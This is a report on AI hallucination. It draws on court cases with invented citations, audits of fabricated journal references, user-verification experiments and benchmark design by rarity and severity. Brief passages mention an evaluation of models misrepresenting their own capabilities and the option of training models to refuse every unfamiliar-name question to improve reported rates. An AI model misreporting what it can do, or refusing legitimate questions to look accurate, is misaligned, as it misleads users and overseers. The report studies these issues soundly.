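| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
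| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The first two counts come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The last comes from Vaquill AI, a legal technology company, which reports that 1,492 of the cases were in the United States. The total is still rising quickly, but at a steady pace since December 2025. The steady pace may reflect how fast Charlotin and his contributors can find and enter cases as much as how often the errors occur.

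Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 errors in court cases involving AI hallucinations. Citations of nonexistent cases made up 53% of the errors, misrepresentations of real ones 26% and false quotations 20%. In 60% of the American cases, the people responsible were representing themselves.

The database is good evidence that invented rulings keep reaching courts in many countries, but it cannot show how common they are. An invented ruling enters the database only if someone notices it, a court mentions it and a contributor finds the decision. Nobody knows how many filings contain invented rulings that courts have missed, or how many people used a model and filed only correct citations.

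The high share of invented citations may partly reflect how easy they are to catch. An opposing lawyer can find out within minutes that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real ruling to notice that it has been misdescribed.

### Tracing an invented reference to its source

A published reference doesn't show how the writer found it. Even in court cases, where a judge may demand an explanation, most of the decisions in Charlotin's database do not name the model, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026). The tools named in the rest include both general assistants and specialist legal tools, but it is hard to tell from case counts which kind is safer without knowing how many people use each.

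The audits also do not show whether the model had access to search. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the late increase, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, may reflect the arrival of assistants that search the web and add citations automatically. Topaz's team instead points to the 100 to 200 days that a paper usually takes to appear in a journal. That delay cannot fully explain the timing, because it is much shorter than 18 months and because the rise on arXiv, where authors post papers without waiting for a journal, also steepened in mid-2024. People may also have taken time to start using models for references, but no audit has data that could settle which explanation is right.

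Invented references do not always come from a language model. The *Lancet* audit could not determine causes, but it mentions misconduct and paper mills, businesses that produce fake papers for sale, as possibilities. Two authors appeared on eleven papers in the same surgical journal, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total. A paper mill may also use a language model.

There is good indirect evidence, including the timing, that models cause much of the increase. Zhao and colleagues also found more invented references in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, with a correlation of 0.44. Individual papers with more of these signs also had more invented references. But software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, and a paper written with a model's help may still have references that its author chose.

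The audits also do not count the correct references that models supplied, so they do not give a hallucination rate for any model. Very different amounts of model use could produce the same audit result. If every invented reference in PubMed Central came from a model and authors removed none of them, models that invented 56.8% of their references, like the worst in *How LLMs Cite*, would have to have written about 0.5% of all references in the archive to produce Zhao's rate of 0.27%. Models that invented 11.4%, like the best, would have to have written about 2.4%. If authors using the best model had caught nine out of ten invented references before publication, that share would rise to about a fifth.

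## Studies of whether people check the answers

A wrong birthday does little harm if the reader looks it up before using it. Badhe and colleagues suggested that this seldom happens with obscure facts, because the people who ask about them cannot verify the answers. They are right only if people ask about things they do not know, fail to notice wrong answers, and leave those answers unchecked. Researchers have studied each of these behaviors with human subjects, but rarely with questions chosen for their obscurity.

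### What people ask chatbots

People usually ask about facts they don't know, but those facts need not be rare. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia needs help, and any current assistant will answer correctly. The claim that errors fall where users need help depends on people often asking about rare facts, and that assumption is the least supported part of the argument.

The available figures describe the kinds of task people use chatbots for. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, cite an estimate that about 10% of the world's adults use ChatGPT at least weekly, and that one in four queries seeks information. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. In the previous 30 days, 49.9% had used one for research or recommendations, 38.6% for writing or editing,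 and 15.5% for homework or studying. Neither source records how rare the facts were or what the users already knew. "Research or recommendations" could include both looking up an ancestor's regiment and finding a dinner recipe. The entities that *WildHallucinations* took from real conversations show that people do ask about subjects without Wikipedia pages, but not how often.

Many requests also concern things the user knows well. Someone who asks an assistant to tidy up her own letter can see whether it changed the facts. So the typical request may carry little risk, even if obscure questions carry a lot.

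### Telling a wrong answer from a right one

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can tell from an answer's wording if it is right. Each of 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. The researchers included many questions on which the models' confidence was low, so only about half of the exam answers and 63% of the trivia answers were right.

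Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59–60% on the measure of discrimination described earlier, which is little better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities did much better, at 75–78%. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but readers did not get it from the explanations.

In further experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when given only a statement of the model's certainty. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This supports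 the earlier worry that adding related details to a false answer makes it more convincing.

Participants who thought they knew a topic well were not reliably better at judging answers about it. However, these participants were not experts. When they overruled the model on an exam question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. The researchers told participants in the trivia experiments not to look anything up, so the results measure how well people can spot an error, not whether they would have checked the answers.

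Warren and colleagues found a similarly small difference between ratings of right and wrong answers in a much larger experiment. They showed each of 5,151 American users a screenshot of one chatbot answer, about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong, such as one that gave the starting dose of labetalol as 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg. On a five-point scale of accuracy, participants rated the right answers 3.78 on average and the wrong ones 3.63.

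A wrong explanation can leave people worse off than no help. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers each judged whether 20 difficult claims were true. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Some participants had no help, some had ten Wikipedia passages, and some had an explanation by ChatGPT, which reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows the share of claims that participants judged correctly.

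| | No help | Wikipedia passages | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Claims ChatGPT got right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Claims ChatGPT got wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |

People with ChatGPT's explanation took about one minute per claim, while those with the passages took two and a half. The first group was no less accurate overall, but only because the explanations were usually right. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they did not notice the difference. Some said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject. These remarks are anecdotal, but they directly support the idea that people are easiest to mislead about what they do not know. Each group had only 16 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

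People can accept wrong answers even when they need no outside knowledge to catch the error. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which 1,372 people solved short reasoning puzzles whose answers anyone can check by working through them. Some could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers controlled whether its advice was right. Faulty advice made people less accurate than those without an assistant, and consulting the assistant raised their confidence even when it led them to a wrong answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people become less willing to admit they don't know even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

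These experiments show that people are poor at spotting errors on subjects they don't know well. None of them compared common facts with rare ones, so they don't show whether people are worse at spotting errors about obscure facts.

### How often people check

Surveys differ widely on how often people check the answers. In Warren's survey of 1,000 users, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified answers, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. The gap between 1.4% and 38% for people who always check probably depends a great deal on whom the researchers asked and how they worded the question.

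Behavioral records suggest that checking is uncommon. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) tracked participants' mouse movements and found that they checked citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that included them, or about 10%. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students clicked on references most often when using ChatGPT, at a rate of about 12%. Their average satisfaction was still above 4 out of 5 for most of the chatbots. The second study is very small, and participants in both had less reason to care about the answers than people asking their own questions.

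Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record which pages 199 participants visited while answering six hard factual questions. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and three of the six were wrong. Participants could open a web search with one click or use any other source. Some checked every answer and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. If this is also true outside the experiment, people will not focus their checks on the obscure questions where errors are most common. But all six questions were hard, so the experiment could not show whether the same people check less when a question is easy.

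People also fail to ask the chatbot again when its answer looks wrong. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had 90 participants choose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length, using either a search engine or a tool based on GPT-3.5. On the first four pairs, 92% of choices were correct with search and 95% with the model. The fifth pair included a car whose cargo space the model often misreported, giving the figure with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Accuracy on this pair was 93% with search and 47% with the model. The wrong figure was suspiciously small for a large car, but nobody who saw it asked for that figure again. Afterwards, the two groups rated their tools as about equally reliable.

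### Hard to check, or just unchecked

Some facts are hard to check, such as a birth recorded only in a parish register that is not online. Other facts have plenty of online sources that disagree. One of Yazan's questions asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers' answer was 2009, but the chatbot sometimes suggested 2000. The researchers had chosen wrong answers like this one from the most common misleading answers in search results.

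A web search may not help with questions like these. Participants who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, although those who consulted additional AI tools were. This may apply only to questions chosen for their misleading search results. But Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments on false news by Aslett and co-authors, in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. Checking an answer online can therefore strengthen even a careful user's belief in an error.

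References to published papers are easier to check, because anyone can search for a title in a few seconds. Authors, reviewers and editors have nevertheless let thousands of invented references into print, and publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit. Authors, reviewers and editors usually know the subject, so lack of expertise cannot be the main explanation.

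The time required may partly explain why reviewers don't always check references. The *Lancet* audit covered about 39 references per paper, which would take a reviewer 13 minutes at 20 seconds each. With 1 in 277 papers affected, a reviewer would spend about 60 hours, on average, to find each affected paper. A reviewer might reasonably decide that this isn't worthwhile, though software could do much of the work. An author who took references from a model would find an invented one much sooner. If the model invents even a tenth of its references, finding one would take about ten searches, or a little over three minutes.

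A quick search can show whether a cited paper exists, but someone has to read the paper to find out whether it supports the claim. When GPT-5.2 answered HalluHard's research questions with search, few of its claims had a bad reference, but the cited sources did not support about half of the claims. Checking only titles would have missed most of these problems.

### When errors become rare

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied how people supervise autopilots and other automatic systems. They found that people tend to trust a system more, and monitor it less closely, as its failures become rarer, a pattern called automation complacency. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, which concludes that the more accurate an AI system becomes, the more an employer must pay its human supervisors to stay vigilant.

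People searching for something, including errors, also miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rarer. This is called the low-prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found it in people who label images, and combining several people's judgments did not remove it. In one experiment, when 10% of the images contained a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets.

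Users can miss fewer errors in total with a more accurate model, even if they miss a larger share of them. If 20 of a model's 100 answers are wrong and the user misses half of these, 10 errors go undetected. If a better model makes only five errors and the user misses four, the total falls from ten to four. Once a user misses half of all errors, halving the number of errors can't increase the number missed. The total can still rise if people use the model more. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications and halves its error rate, and so approves 50% more harmful ones.

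The chatbot experiments described here do not test either effect, because none of them varied how often the model was wrong. In Spatharioti's first experiment, the error came after four routine tasks, and participants' failure to question it is consistent with complacency. But no group met errors earlier, so they might have missed it anyway. In the other experiments, between a fifth and a half of the answers were wrong and people still accepted many of them, so people can miss a chatbot's errors even when errors are common. If rarity does make errors harder to detect, people may catch even fewer in everyday use than in these experiments. The comparison with image labelling is imperfect, though, because people can find a target in an image by looking carefully but can't tell that a birthday is wrong just by reading it.

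There is better evidence that trust depends on the errors people know about. Warren and colleagues later told participants whether the answer they had seen was right. Among those who had seen some indication of the chatbot's confidence, trust fell by 1.4 points on the five-point scale if the answer was wrong and rose by about 0.5 if it was right. An error that nobody notices cannot lower trust in this way, so people could trust a chatbot too much if it is right about familiar subjects and wrong about obscure ones.

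Even when people notice an error, they may lose less trust in the model if the question was hard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought a model was less accurate after it failed at an easy task than after it failed at a difficult one. Users may therefore be more forgiving when they catch a chatbot inventing a minor cyclist's birthday than when they catch it getting Einstein's wrong.

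### Who checks more, and what helps

Some people take more care when it matters. In Warren's survey, 38.9% said they double-checked when a subject was important or high-stakes, and participants in the experiment rated medical answers as less accurate than the others. Several participants in *Calibrated Trust* reported that they consistently verified answers for academic or professional work. The study suggests that people who don't verify often lack the knowledge to do so, but one participant reported checking more when they knew less, which would protect them fairly well on obscure questions.

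There is little evidence about experts. Court cases show that some lawyers have filed invented citations without checking them, and that other lawyers and judges have caught these by looking them up. Lawyers have a strong incentive to find mistakes in an opponent's filing, but most chatbot users have no opponent checking the answers they rely on.

People who check less do not always get worse results. Yazan and colleagues cite a study by Kaiser and co-authors in which people using ChatGPT visited fewer websites than people using Google but did no worse at choosing the best option. They also cite a study by Kim and co-authors on medical questions, in which people who could consult an AI system were less accurate than those who could not, even though web search helped. Whether it is safe to skip the check depends on how often the model is right about the subject, which the user may not know.

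Changes to the interface can make people check more. In their second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues had 120 participants use a GPT-3-based tool that highlighted a figure in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the question that the model tended to get wrong, 26% of participants chose correctly without highlighting. This rose to 53% with red highlighting, and to 58% when the tool also marked more probable figures in green. The improvement came largely from people asking the tool again. Among participants who had put the whole comparison into one query, 2 of 19 asked a useful follow-up question without highlighting, compared with 15 of 31 with it.

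The researchers had chosen an error to which the model assigned a low probability, so the highlighting flagged it. It would not flag a false figure that the model repeats with confidence.

Other interventions have helped less. Steyvers and colleagues estimated from their data that people would judge answers better if the model's wording matched its internal confidence. But this did not improve participants' own answers to the exam questions, because they did not know the right answer even when they suspected the model was wrong. In Si's study, participants relied less on wrong explanations when ChatGPT argued both for and against each claim, but they were no more accurate overall than people who read the Wikipedia passages.

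Confidence labels can also mislead readers. Warren and colleagues labeled answers as high or low confidence regardless of whether they were correct. Participants rated the accuracy of answers labeled high confidence at 3.77 on average, and those labeled low confidence at 3.62. The label affected their ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct.

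## Why one average rate can mislead

A published hallucination rate is an average over the questions in a test. An accurate rate can still be of little use to a genealogist, because the model may get her questions wrong far more often than those in the test, and she may notice fewer of the errors.

### The average as a weighted sum

Suppose we sort a test's questions into *n* kinds, such as common and rare. If kind *k* makes up a share *w*ₖ of the test, and the model gives false answers to a share *h*ₖ of those questions, then

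average hallucination rate = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

A model's average error rate depends on its error rate for each kind of question and on each kind's share of the test, which the test's makers choose. The same model therefore gets a different average when the mix of questions changes. This is why most models' scores fell when Artificial Analysis removed the easy questions from its closed-book test.

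In an invented example, a model gives false answers to 0.5% of common questions and 20% of rare ones, and users catch 80% of the errors on common questions and 10% of those on rare ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 questions.

| | 1% of questions are rare | 10% of questions are rare |
|---|---|---|
| False answers to common questions | 495 | 450 |
| False answers to rare questions | 200 | 2,000 |
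| Average hallucination rate | 0.7% | 2.45% |
| Rare questions' share of all errors | 29% | 82% |
| Undetected errors on common questions | 99 | 90 |
| Undetected errors on rare questions | 180 | 1,800 |
| Rare questions' share of undetected errors | 65% | 95% |

Someone who asks only rare questions gets a false answer one time in five, whether 10% or 1% of the test questions are rare. That is eight times the test's average error rate in the first case and 29 times in the second. Users also notice a smaller share of the errors on rare questions, which widens the gap between this person and someone who asks only common questions. The first misses 18 errors in every 100 questions, while the second misses one in every 1,000.

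A small test may include too few rare questions to measure a model's error rate on them. If 1% of a test's 1,000 questions are rare, the test has only ten rare questions, and a model that gets 20% of such questions wrong has an 11% chance of getting all ten right. Measuring that 20% to within about three percentage points takes roughly 700 rare questions, or about 70,000 questions picked at random.

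Badhe and colleagues argue that single aggregate scores hide failures on rare cases. They cite work on medical imaging by Oakden-Rayner and co-authors, who call the problem hidden stratification. A model that reads scans can have high overall accuracy and still consistently miss a rare but aggressive cancer. Badhe and colleagues see a similar gap in law. GPT-4 scored at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, but audits found that models often invented citations for obscure or local jurisdictions.

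### Adding severity

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If users catch a share *d*ₖ of the errors of kind *k*, and each undetected error of that kind does an average amount of harm *s*ₖ, then

expected harm per question = the sum of *w*ₖ*h*ₖ(1 − *d*ₖ)*s*ₖ over all kinds

This third weight can change which kind of question matters most. If 10% of the questions in the example are rare, an undetected error on a common question would have to do 20 times as much harm as one on a rare question for the two kinds to do equal harm in total. If 1% are rare, it would have to do only 1.8 times as much, which could easily be the case. A wrong dose for a common drug can injure someone, while a wrong birthday for a minor cyclist usually harms nobody. Most errors could therefore be on rare questions without most of the harm coming from them. But errors about other obscure facts, such as treatments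 for rare diseases or filing deadlines in local courts, can be serious.

The formula assumes that, within each kind, people are no more likely to catch a serious error than a trivial one. This is probably too pessimistic, since many people say they double-check when a subject is important. Treating serious and trivial errors as separate kinds would solve the problem, given enough data.

Asgari and colleagues (2025) graded hallucinations by severity in a clinical study. Grading each error takes expert time, so developers sometimes sort questions by subject instead. OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*. This figure is useful, but it doesn't separate dangerous errors from trivial ones, such as the wrong year of approval for a heart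 drug. Because it is a relative reduction, it also doesn't show how many errors remain. The rate could have fallen from 2% to just under 1%, or from 20% to 9.5%.

### One model, several rates

Different measures of hallucination can give very different rates for the same model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model a rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A few days later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol.

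The 4.2% may have little to do with facts about the world. OpenAI lists the benchmark under alignment, alongside tests of whether the model stays within its permissions. The same announcement describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", which tests for misleading claims by a model about its own capabilities. It reports that in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it could do. Since 12.2% is 2.9 times 4.2%, the benchmark is probably this evaluation. If so, it would count a false claim to have access to a tool, but not a wrong answer about someone's birthday.

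The figure also changed after publication. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. Astra's rate was 4.2% in the first copies, 2% later that afternoon, and 4.2% again by the next evening. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. That is a reasonable explanation for a small change, but a few points is a large change to a rate of 4.2%.

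Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that Astra's system card did not give the number of items in this benchmark. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can work out the margin of error. With 500 items, the 95% margin would be about 1.8 percentage points either way, and with 10,000 it would be about 0.4.

The 51% comes from a closed-book test of specialist facts, so it is much more relevant to obscure questions. But it is a share of only the responses that were not right, and many readers will take it as a share of all answers. We can estimate the difference from Astra's net score (right answers minus wrong ones). At maximum effort, the setting that produced the 51%, this score was at most 43 in the *AA-Omniscience* ranking, so Astra's accuracy was at most about 62%. Sol's accuracy was four points lower. The table uses these upper limits. If both models were less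 accurate, both would have given more wrong answers.

| Estimated results | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 58% | 62% |
| Wrong | 39% | 19% |
| Declined or partly answered | 3% | 19% |
| Wrong, as a share of all responses not right | 92% | 51% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 40% | 24% |

So Astra's hallucination rate on one test is 19%, 24% or 51%, depending on the denominator. The 24% rate is the most useful for someone about to rely on an answer Astra has given, provided the question resembles those in the test.

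OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a third measure. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors, removed identifying details, and gave the conversations to the new model. It measured how often the new responses contained any error and how often they repeated the error the user had reported. Astra did substantially better than Sol on both. OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination and that the rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

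This test is closer to real use than a quiz, but the choice of conversations limits it. Users can report only the errors they notice, so the set probably contains few of the undetected errors that matter most for obscure facts. The set is also unusually hard for any model whose past failures it contains, so if Sol was one of the earlier models, some of Astra's advantage could come from this selection.

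The hallucination leaderboard from Vectara, a company that sells document-search software, ranks models by how often their summaries of supplied documents are inconsistent with the source. It counts both misreadings of the source and unsupported additions as hallucinations. A model that summarised an article about Jacques Hanegraaf and correctly added his birthday from memory could lose marks, although the same date would be a right answer in a closed-book test.

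Since 2023, Vectara has used an automatic detector to find hallucinations. Tamber, Bao and colleagues acknowledge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that current detectors have limitations. They also report that models frequently add unsupported information or contradict a document even when it is relevant to the question. Vectara's leaderboard is useful to a company that wants to summarise its own contracts, but it provides very little evidence of how often models hallucinate on closed-book questions about obscure people.

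Even two figures from the same test can look very different. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%* reports results from OpenAI's system card for an earlier model, which OpenAI tested on thousands of prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations.

| | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
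| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

If GPT-5.2's errors occurred independently and were all major, about seven claims per response would turn a 0.8% error rate per claim into a 5.8% rate per response. The size of the improvement also depends on the measure and on which earlier model is used for comparison. By claims, GPT-5.2's rate is 47% lower than GPT-5.1's and 27% lower than GPT-5's. By responses, it is 34% and 21% lower, respectively. These figures don't measure how the model did on the rare facts in those conversations, or how many there were.

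### The case for averages

A company that runs an assistant needs to know how many false answers the assistant gives. If the test questions are a random sample of its users' questions, the average rate is the right measure. At a rate of 2.45%, a million answers contain about 24,500 false ones, and sorting them by how rare the facts are would not change the total.

The average does not show how many of those errors users will miss, though. Suppose a second model has a 2.45% error rate on both common and rare questions. If 10% of questions are rare, it makes as many errors as the model in the invented example. But with the same detection rates, users would miss about 660 of its errors in 100,000 questions, compared with 1,890 for the first model. A company that cares about undetected errors therefore also needs separate error rates for common and rare questions.

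Averages also make models easier to compare than long lists of separate rates do. If one model makes fewer errors on every kind of question, it will have the lower average error rate whatever the mix of questions. But averages can mislead when models have different strengths. Suppose that model A gets 0.5% of common questions and 20% of rare ones wrong, while model B gets 1.5% and 5% wrong. Model A has the lower average if fewer than 6.25% of the questions are rare, and model B does if more are. The ranking then depends on the share of rare questions in the test, which its designers may never have considered.

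People who run rankings usually account for this in their advice. An earlier version of the *AA-Omniscience* page recommended choosing a model for the particular use rather than for its general performance, because performance varied so much. That ranking penalizes wrong answers, which discourages guessing but doesn't change the mix of questions.

Models with better averages usually do better on rare facts too, which is the best empirical argument for using averages. In Kandpal's experiments, larger models were more accurate at every level of rarity. Astra's results on specialist facts also point this way, since it got more questions right than Sol and about half as many wrong. Its rate of wrong answers was 19 percentage points lower than Sol's. By the estimates above, about four of those points could have come from knowing more, and the rest from declining to answer more often. Both help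 a user who would otherwise have believed a false answer, though only knowing more gives that user the fact.

But a lower average error rate doesn't guarantee a lower rate on rare questions. If 1% of questions are rare and the model in the invented example cuts its error rate on common ones from 0.5% to 0.1%, its average falls from 0.7% to 0.3%, but its rate on rare questions stays at 20%. Real models have shown less extreme versions of this. Thinking reduced Gemini-3-Pro's recall failures on both popular and rare pages, but by a larger proportion on the popular ones. Larger models in some families were also more willing to make claims about invented names. An improved average therefore suggests some improvement on rare questions, but it doesn't show how much.

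Errors on common questions also reach more people. If an assistant gave the wrong emergency number for a large country, thousands of people might see it, whereas a mistake about someone's great-great-uncle may mislead one family. An average over real traffic reflects this difference because it counts a question each time someone asks it, unlike a test that lists every fact once. In the invented example with 1% rare questions, common questions cause 71% of all errors, so a developer who wanted to reduce the total would be right to start with them.

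On the other hand, when thousands of people see an error, it is more likely that someone will recognise and report it. The developer can then use the report to check the next model, as OpenAI's test on reported conversations shows. Perhaps nobody will ever report the mistake about the great-great-uncle. Popularity therefore increases both the number of people who see an error and the chance that it is corrected. Only data on how quickly developers fix common errors could show which effect is larger.

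Defenders of averages can also point out that the user's other sources make mistakes. If a model gets 20% of dates wrong and a family tree website gets 30% of the same dates wrong, someone who switches to the model is better off. This is a good argument against expecting models to be perfect. Even the official compilation of unemployment insurance law had omissions, and people who check false news by searching online can end up more convinced that it is true.

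However, the comparison has to use the same questions. Average error rates of 1% for a model and 2% for an encyclopaedia would not measure accuracy on dates that appear in neither. A person without a chatbot may find no answer at all, which is often less harmful than a false one. The model is probably the best source available for some obscure questions, while a parish register is much better for others. We would need error rates for both on matched samples of rare facts to say which case is more common.

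### Rates by rarity

Badhe and colleagues call for tests that report results separately by frequency, by importance within a field, or by how well a group or subject is represented. To report by frequency, testers would sort questions into bands by how rare the facts are and publish the hallucination rate for each band. Developers could measure rarity by counts from their own training text, and outsiders could use popularity as a proxy. Each band would need several hundred questions with reliable answers, which are hard to find for the rarest facts. Badhe and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet certify a model's competence on rare facts without costly manual audits.

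A weak proxy for rarity would make a model look more accurate on rare facts than it is. Suppose a model gets 20% of rare questions wrong and 0.5% of common ones, but 30% of the questions in the "rare" band are actually about common facts. The published error rate for that band would then be about 14%.

Developers could also improve the figures without improving the model. They could define rare subjects as those with little-read Wikipedia pages, which would leave out facts that appear nowhere on Wikipedia. They could also train the model to decline every question about an unfamiliar name, which would bring the hallucination rate in the rarest band close to zero. Publishing how often the model answers correctly and how often it declines in each band would expose these refusals. Training on the test questions is another risk, which testers can reduce by keeping some questions private, as Artificial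 Analysis does.

Rewarding models for knowing rare facts can also conflict with privacy. Badhe and colleagues cite work by Carlini and co-authors, who found that models are most likely to leak rare training examples word for word. A test full of private individuals' birthdays would encourage developers to make models memorise them. Testers can avoid this by using obscure facts about places, laws, species and historical figures.

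### Severity-weighted scores

To weight errors by severity, testers need to know how people will use the answers, and they need experts who can judge what might happen if someone believed each false claim. Experts may disagree, so at least two should grade each error, and the testers should report how often the grades match.

The choice of weights can decide which model scores better. Suppose one model makes ten minor errors and another makes one severe error. The second model scores better if a severe error counts as five minor ones, but worse if it counts as 20. A developer that picked the weights after seeing the results could choose the ranking. It could also argue that borderline errors are minor. Publishing the number of errors in each severity grade would let readers apply their own weights.

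A simpler method is to fail any work that contains a serious error. Artificial Analysis does this in a test of legal work that it built with Harvey, a legal AI company. Models complete 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice, and a piece of work gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. But this rule treats one material error the same as ten, and the test checks work against supplied documents, so it does not measure recall of obscure facts.

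Any rate based on claims also creates an incentive to write more. An answer with one false claim among five has an error rate of 20%. Adding 15 safe, obvious claims would reduce the rate to 5% without removing the false one. Similarly, longer answers can score higher on OpenAI's health tests without being more useful, so OpenAI deducts points for length. In its test for clinicians, it deducts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Counting serious errors per answer would deal with padding more directly.

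### Rates for a stated group of users

A library could measure how often a model misinforms genealogists, and a hospital could do the same for its pharmacists. Each would need a sample of the questions the group actually asks, including those its members would be embarrassed to share, and the correct answer to each question. The error rate would reflect the group's mix of common and rare questions, so nobody would have to define rarity.

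A global average can also hide differences between countries and languages. Badhe and colleagues describe a test of everyday cultural knowledge in which models did well on questions about the United States but much worse on questions in Amharic about Ethiopia. Because both the country and the language change, the comparison does not show which matters more, but someone asking about Ethiopia in Amharic would face both differences.

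A developer could choose a group for which the model makes few errors, or define the group loosely. "Legal users" might include law students revising famous cases as well as lawyers looking for local rulings. The group's rate is also still an average, and a genealogist who asks mainly about kings will see fewer errors than one who asks about farm labourers. Narrower groups reduce this problem, but they leave fewer questions to test and make it harder to protect the privacy of the people who asked them.

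Artificial Analysis breaks down its results by subject, including law, health and software engineering. It colours each subject's scores relative to the best and worst models in that subject. The colours help a lawyer choose between models, but the best model would get the same colour even if all the models were unreliable. Subject is also a poor substitute for rarity, since law includes both famous Supreme Court cases and district court rulings that hardly anyone cites.

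For most readers, error rates by rarity would probably be the most useful addition to the average, because readers can weight them by their own mix of questions. In the invented example, a genealogist who estimates that 60% of her questions are rare would expect about 12% of the answers she gets to be false. This estimate is rough but much closer to her situation than 0.7%. She would still need a model that shows less confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones to help her tell which answers are false. Yona and colleagues recommend that testers measure this ability directly, along with how many right answers a model withholds to avoid errors.
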